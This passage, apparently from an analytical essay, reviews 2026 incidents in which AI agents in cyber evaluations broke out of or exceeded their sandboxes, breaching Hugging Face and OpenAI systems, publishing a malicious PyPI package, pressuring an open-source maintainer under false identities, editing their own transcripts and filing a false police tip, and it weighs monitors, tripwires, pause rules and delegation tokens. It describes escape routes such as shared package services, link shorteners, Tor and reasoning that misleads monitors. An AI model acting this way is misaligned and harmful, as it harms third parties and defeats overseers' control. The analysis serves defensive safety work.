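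This was partly a failure of interpretation. OpenAI acknowledged in a later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. Fixing a flaw in a package service and resuming work makes sense if the flaw is the problem, but a model that keeps looking for any way out will then look for another flaw.

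OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web goes further in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to evaluations launched in July. OpenAI would have had to keep such evaluations paused until it understood what the agents were doing or had closed every path out through shared services.

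### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation and no access to OpenAI's logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers entered through flaws in its processing of user-uploaded datasets. Its fixed controls therefore failed too, and its detector found the intrusion only after the agents were inside. The detector uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in security records, and a combination of signals revealed the attack.

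The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the response was slower before.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, but the attack had already slowed. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs, so the attack may have lost most of its force for reasons unrelated to any defence.

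Adaptive safeguards also hindered the analysis of the attack. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine and first tried commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters.

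The two companies needed each other's records to work out what had happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service and asked for their removal. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. Zhao's advice to compare an agent's log with records from other systems would have applied here.

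### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI's own discovery began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool sent an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. By then, agents had moved on from Hugging Face and were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The agents continued to gain access while staff investigated. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59, they gained full control of a machine outside their containers, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

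Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI fully blocked new launches of the evaluation by 20 July, and on 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved. They then found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Carrying out a decision to stop also requires an accurate list of what is running.

### Would newer monitors have prevented it?

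After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its adaptive defences would have caught the agents. The most important of these defences is a monitor that reads an agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down between actions. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly for its internal coding agents and much less for research runs. It now believes its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

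The agents reached the internet on 8 July and first obtained files from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. Paging staff more than a day before the agents obtained the files might still have been too late to keep them inside the boundary, but staff could have protected Hugging Face by stopping the runs.

The monitor would plausibly have detected something, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. Anthropic keeps such text away from Claude Code's classifier because an agent might use it to justify a bad action. In the OpenAI incident, that text would have been strong evidence against the agents. But a model that expected someone to check its reasoning might write less freely. Some agents also altered small parts of their own transcripts as an experiment, so a monitor needs a record that the agents can't change.

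The result is still weaker evidence than a test on new cases, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its detection of this type of behaviour, and the monitor now in use may have benefited. The company also does not give a false-alarm rate. Even a low rate would matter, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, according to Wijk and colleagues.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also applied its automatic reviewer from Codex to some of the recorded runs, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the share of harmless actions that the reviewer would have flagged. Whether flagging most dangerous actions is enough depends on how OpenAI uses the reviewer. If a flag makes a person stop the run, one correct flag may be enough. If the reviewer only blocks individual actions,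 every action it misses goes ahead, and the agent can share the result with hundreds of other agents.

In a third experiment, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and harness it uses in Codex. Their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is a large effect for a safeguard that mostly works by influencing the model. But with tens of thousands of agents, a small remaining tendency could still lead to a break-in. A single agent found the Hugging Face tokens and developed the first successful method of extracting files.

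OpenAI's usual cyber classifiers would also have flagged the activity, but they would have flagged the work that ExploitGym requires too. An evaluation of hacking ability can't run if a filter blocks all hacking, so it needs a reviewer that can distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else. A fixed list of each agent's permitted targets would make that judgement much easier, and the network controls could enforce the same list.

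No outside party has checked these retrospective results. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, the sighting in May or the alert of 19 July. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and some of those agents made mistakes that the researchers took a while to notice.

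### Closing the indirect paths

OpenAI has changed both the boundary and how it responds when something crosses it. High-risk code must now run in virtual-machine sandboxes, as it does in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Separate controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster limit network access. Technical controls are also supposed to prevent agents from changing their own network limits. On 19 July, agents had changed those limits by opening new entry points from the internet.

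OpenAI's most relevant change was to limit indirect paths to the internet. It removed Artifactory from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach. It now bars high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, directly or through another service, apart from a cached service that specific tasks need.

That exception will need close attention, because in May agents in an unrelated workload used the web cache then in use to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites. A cache that can only return stored pages is much safer than one that passes new requests to the internet. OpenAI still lets some other research workloads fetch live pages, case by case.

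OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that legitimate work has no reason to touch. For example, a company can leave a false password where only an intruder would find it and raise an alarm when anyone uses it. A tripwire follows a simple rule and should cause few false alarms, so it is useful alongside a monitor that has to classify thousands of unusual but harmless actions. A tripwire can't detect an agent that never comes across the decoy.

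Finally, OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly. Engineers change such systems all the time, so a boundary that passed one test may have a gap a few months later.

### The authority to stop a run

The new rule for alerts would have mattered most on 27 June. When an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, an experiment continued unless someone decided that the evidence justified stopping it.

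The June responders had confirmed that agents were using Artifactory in ways OpenAI had not intended. They had little basis for calling the alert false, so under the new rule they should have paused the run.

The effect on 19 July is easier to estimate. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If notification had taken the full 30 minutes and the decision to pause another 30, the pause would have begun at 13:03. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, so a pause that took effect promptly would probably have prevented this. This estimate assumes that OpenAI would have applied the same rule to that day's alert, although it wrote the rule for its reasoning monitor and the alert came from a different tool.

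A pause also has to work technically. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. It is also working on a way to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. Neither was finished when the technical report came out in August.

The rule could become a burden if the monitor often raises false alarms. Every alarm that staff can't resolve in half an hour would interrupt research, and the people on call might start to dismiss alarms too quickly, much as Claude Code's users approved commands without reading them. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Clear rules on restarts are important because the July evaluations resumed before anyone had dealt with the agents' behaviour.

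OpenAI is also changing its training, for example by discouraging agents from exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The events of 6 to 8 July support this view, because the agents found another route after the repairs closed the known ones.

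### Did the controls need to be independent?

OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Agents would then have to "simultaneously circumvent the full suite".

The failure of isolation supports the first part of this argument. OpenAI had a sandbox and a separate network limit, and on 9 July the network limit held after an agent had defeated the sandbox. But both allowed the agent to use Artifactory. The separation between runs also failed because the agents shared Artifactory. One component could therefore undo three protections that seemed independent. A second network layer will help only if it doesn't make the same exception as the first.

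The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert, so detection was not fully separate either. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but an intruder who had them might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

Hugging Face's detector was the most independent because it belonged to another company, used different records and shared no infrastructure with OpenAI's evaluation. It found the intrusion about six days before OpenAI's tool raised its 19 July alert.

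The word "simultaneously" is less convincing, because the agents got past one control at a time over more than six weeks. Much of what they learned in individual runs remained on the message board after those runs ended. Several independent controls give good protection against such a group only if someone notices each breach and repairs it before the agents get past the next one.

More detectors would not have solved this problem. Before the intrusion, OpenAI had received warnings from three fairly independent sources: a team's observations, a network alert and a server failure. All three revealed real misbehaviour, but each depended on people to recognise its importance and halt the evaluations, and those people let them continue or resume.

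## Evaluations in which access exceeded authority: the AISI and Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws to reach the internet. In other tests that came to light in 2026, agents attacked or misled outsiders without breaking any boundary, because they already had internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had granted that access on purpose, whereas in Anthropic's tests the agents had it by mistake.

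### Open internet by design

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find something such as a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems but could use the internet to download tools. Like OpenAI, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

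In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When its proposal was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to get people or their coding assistants to run files it sent through a transfer service, and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

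The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm but concedes that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The sandbox worked, and the network allowed what AISI had meant it to allow. AISI's mistake was to give the agents such broad internet access. It had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave third parties alone, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within scope, but agents also went out of scope when their instructions were correct.

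### Open internet by mistake

Anthropic intended its own evaluations to be isolated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in environments built by the same partner, Irregular. The agent's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected.

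- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 read that staff at its fictional target would install a certain Python package, which did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials leaked from it to enter the company's database.
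- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped when it recognised the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concluded that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The cyber classifiers were off, the prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A misconfigured network is a deterministic control that allows a connection it should block every time, and there is no sign of the error because the connection works. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to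 refuse access by default to avoid this kind of unnoticed failure.

The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, but it had changed its assessment by September and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of the agent's tool calls one at a time, judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its steps. It would therefore be unwise to rely on an agent to notice when its sandbox is open.

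### What a permission check cannot settle

An agent's access is what the technical controls let it do, and its authority is what the people responsible have asked or allowed it to do. A permission check compares a request with recorded permissions, so it can work correctly and still allow an action that exceeds the agent's authority. AISI's network was supposed to let agents connect to outside sites, so it also allowed the connections that carried the malicious code.

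Narrower rules can bring an agent's access closer to its authority. For example, a proxy could allow downloads but block uploads. The agent could then fetch its tools but couldn't propose changes to someone's project or publish a package. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to tell downloads from uploads, and the rule would still allow some abuses, such as using a stolen password to download customer records.

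A target system's own access checks can also pass when an agent lacks authority. The security company's database accepted the agent's login because the leaked credentials were valid. Anthropic could not have authorised that login, because only a system's owner can permit an attack on it. The agent therefore needed authority from both the party that set the task and the owner of the target, and valid credentials did not show that it had either.

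Sophos takes this as a warning to companies that use agents to test their own defences. Permission to attack one target does not limit where the agent goes, and the agent may attack the company's suppliers without anyone's consent.

Opus 4.7 treated access as authority. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach it from the exercise network and the names matched. That assumption is natural in a hacking exercise, where the organisers normally intend everything within reach to be a target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

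### Searching the records afterwards

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed the agent could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

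The search missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. The search had the same weakness as the original safeguard, since both depended on knowing which environments had internet access.

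Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from its red team, non-cyber evaluations, training environments and subagents (agents that do part of another agent's work). A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first stage flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for each incident, so it would have been useless as a rule for stopping agents.

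An agent's reasoning can mislead a model reviewer. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Withholding the reasoning, as auto mode does, would prevent this error but would also remove evidence like that left by OpenAI's agents. It may be best for reviewers to judge the actions alone first and then use the reasoning only to raise further suspicion.

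### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and their impact minimal.

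The link-shortening case involves a familiar gap in fixed rules. A shortened link forwards the visitor to a different address. If a tool checks only the address the agent supplies, the agent can use a shortened link to reach a page the tool would otherwise refuse. Checking every forwarding step would close this gap.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip never reached detectives because a spam filter caught it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide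 tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Detecting and reporting the incident therefore took more than two months.

This agent had no hacking task and did not need to get past any access control, because the police form is meant for the public. A classifier for cyberattacks would therefore have had little to detect. A fixed rule could have prevented the tip by letting agents fill in forms on live websites but not submit them. The same rule might also have helped in a separate case mentioned in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), where Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, because the browser could have blocked the submission even when the agent did not stop.

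### Blocking while the agent works

| Incident | Why the agent could reach outsiders | Time before discovery or notice |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 25–28 July | Internet open on purpose | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | Internet open by mistake | Up to about 3 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Internet open by mistake | About 7 months |
| False police tip, 18 July | Task used live web pages | 81 days until Anthropic told the police |

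AISI discovered its incident fastest, but partly by luck. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later or not at all. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

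Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks actions during an evaluation. If an agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is more disruptive than auto mode's refusals, but it prevents a persistent agent from trying again.

Such a monitor would have had plenty of time to act in the Mythos 5 run. Within its first 70 actions, the agent decided to publish a malicious package, but it did not succeed until about action 1,400. In between, it tried many e-mail providers, searched for a phone number it could use to register, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Even a monitor that missed most of these steps could have stopped the run in time. Other systems installed the package within an hour of its publication, so a review the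 next day could not have protected them.

When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three main incidents, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. Like OpenAI's retrospective tests, these replays are weaker evidence than a test on new cases.

Later review can find problems that no live monitor was designed to block. When Anthropic reviewed other recent evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that agents had used without compromising any outside system. It could start repairing these before they led to something worse.

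### What the remedies cost an evaluation

Anthropic now asks its partners to seal the sandbox by default, except for the connection to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. A test request from inside the container would probably have revealed Opus 4.7's direct internet access. It might not have revealed the other routes. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task. A thorough check has to include every machine the agent might gain access to and every credential it might find.

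For this reason, Anthropic also wants partners to let the model try to escape before the real test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This takes staff time and computing power, especially because a short trial may miss a rare escape that could occur in an evaluation run thousands of times. A sealed sandbox can also make the results less realistic, because an agent that can't download tools may seem less dangerous than it is. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it.

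Anthropic's second change is to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the description is false and the agent has to guess what the organisers intended, whereas the instruction still applies. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions.

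An experiment by Anthropic suggests that such instructions fade quickly. The researchers inserted a reminder of the scope into the Mythos 5 transcript at points near the harmful actions and let the model continue:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped at once |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
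| No reminder | 0% |

The model was already pursuing a harmful plan in these replays, so an instruction given at the start might work better by preventing the plan. But in a run of more than a thousand actions, it seems safer to repeat the limits regularly, which adds almost nothing to the cost of the run. The main drawback is a less accurate measurement, since a criminal would not respect the limits, and a cautious agent might avoid permitted methods that seem close to them.

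Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. However, an agent with this option might also abandon a difficult task that it could have solved, which would make it look less capable. Anthropic and AISI both plan to check beforehand that their tasks can be solved, which should reduce the need to give up.

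When a classifier ends a task, evaluators also lose data. It is likely to stop the runs of the most persistent and inventive agents, whose abilities the evaluation is meant to measure. If evaluators count these runs as failures, they will underestimate the model. They could instead report these runs separately and let a person decide whether the agent had already solved part of the challenge. The classifier also needs a description of the evaluation's scope so that it doesn't stop permitted hacking.

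During training, the model could also learn to evade the classifier, so Anthropic modified the version it uses there to avoid rewarding evasion. Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks to build the classifier, and at the end of August some were still waiting for manual review or an updated version.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that, after the October cases, Anthropic went further and cut off live web access in all its internal tests. This protects outsiders without relying on the agent's judgement, provided the cutoff works. Anthropic had also believed that the environments in the summer's incidents were cut off from the internet, so the cutoff still has to be verified.

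The drawback is greatest for tests of agents that use the web. Evaluators have to replace live sites with copies, which may be outdated or lack working logins, and agents may behave differently if they recognise a copy. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result does not establish what they would do on the real internet.

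AISI will still allow internet access in some tests, but staff will have to justify it each time, and network controls will limit it more closely. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations. Someone has to work out which sites each test needs. If the list of allowed sites is too short, some challenges will be impossible, which may again push agents towards forbidden routes.

### Carrying proof of authority

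Network rules control where an agent can connect, but they usually contain no record of who asked for the connection or why. A further remedy is to attach a signed record of delegated authority to every request, much like the task tokens that OpenAI recommends. In a hacking evaluation, the chain might look like this:

```
owner of the test network → evaluator   may attack hosts A and B this week
evaluator → agent                       may attack host A today
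agent → subagent                        may scan host A for one hour
```

Each party can pass on all or part of the authority it has received, but no more. Before a request leaves the sandbox, a gateway verifies the signatures and compares the request with the last line. If the subagent tries to scan a real company that shares the target's name, the gateway blocks the request because the company is not host A. It does so even if the network is open, and regardless of what the agent believes about the exercise. The record would also help investigators establish who had permitted an action.

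The chain of delegation has to begin with the owner of the target. Otherwise, an evaluator could sign a permission to attack a stranger's server, and the signature would be valid even though the evaluator had no authority to grant that permission. The gateway also has to cover every route out of the sandbox. PyPI and GitHub don't require proof of delegation, so an agent that finds a route that was overlooked can still act on those sites.

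Even a complete chain depends on how people describe the task. If AISI's record had permitted "internet access for downloading tools", the gateway could have refused the malicious code change because it was an upload. The false police tip would have been harder to stop. The agent's task was to carry out examples on web pages, and filling out a form is an obvious example, so the record would have permitted the tip unless somebody had thought to exclude submissions.
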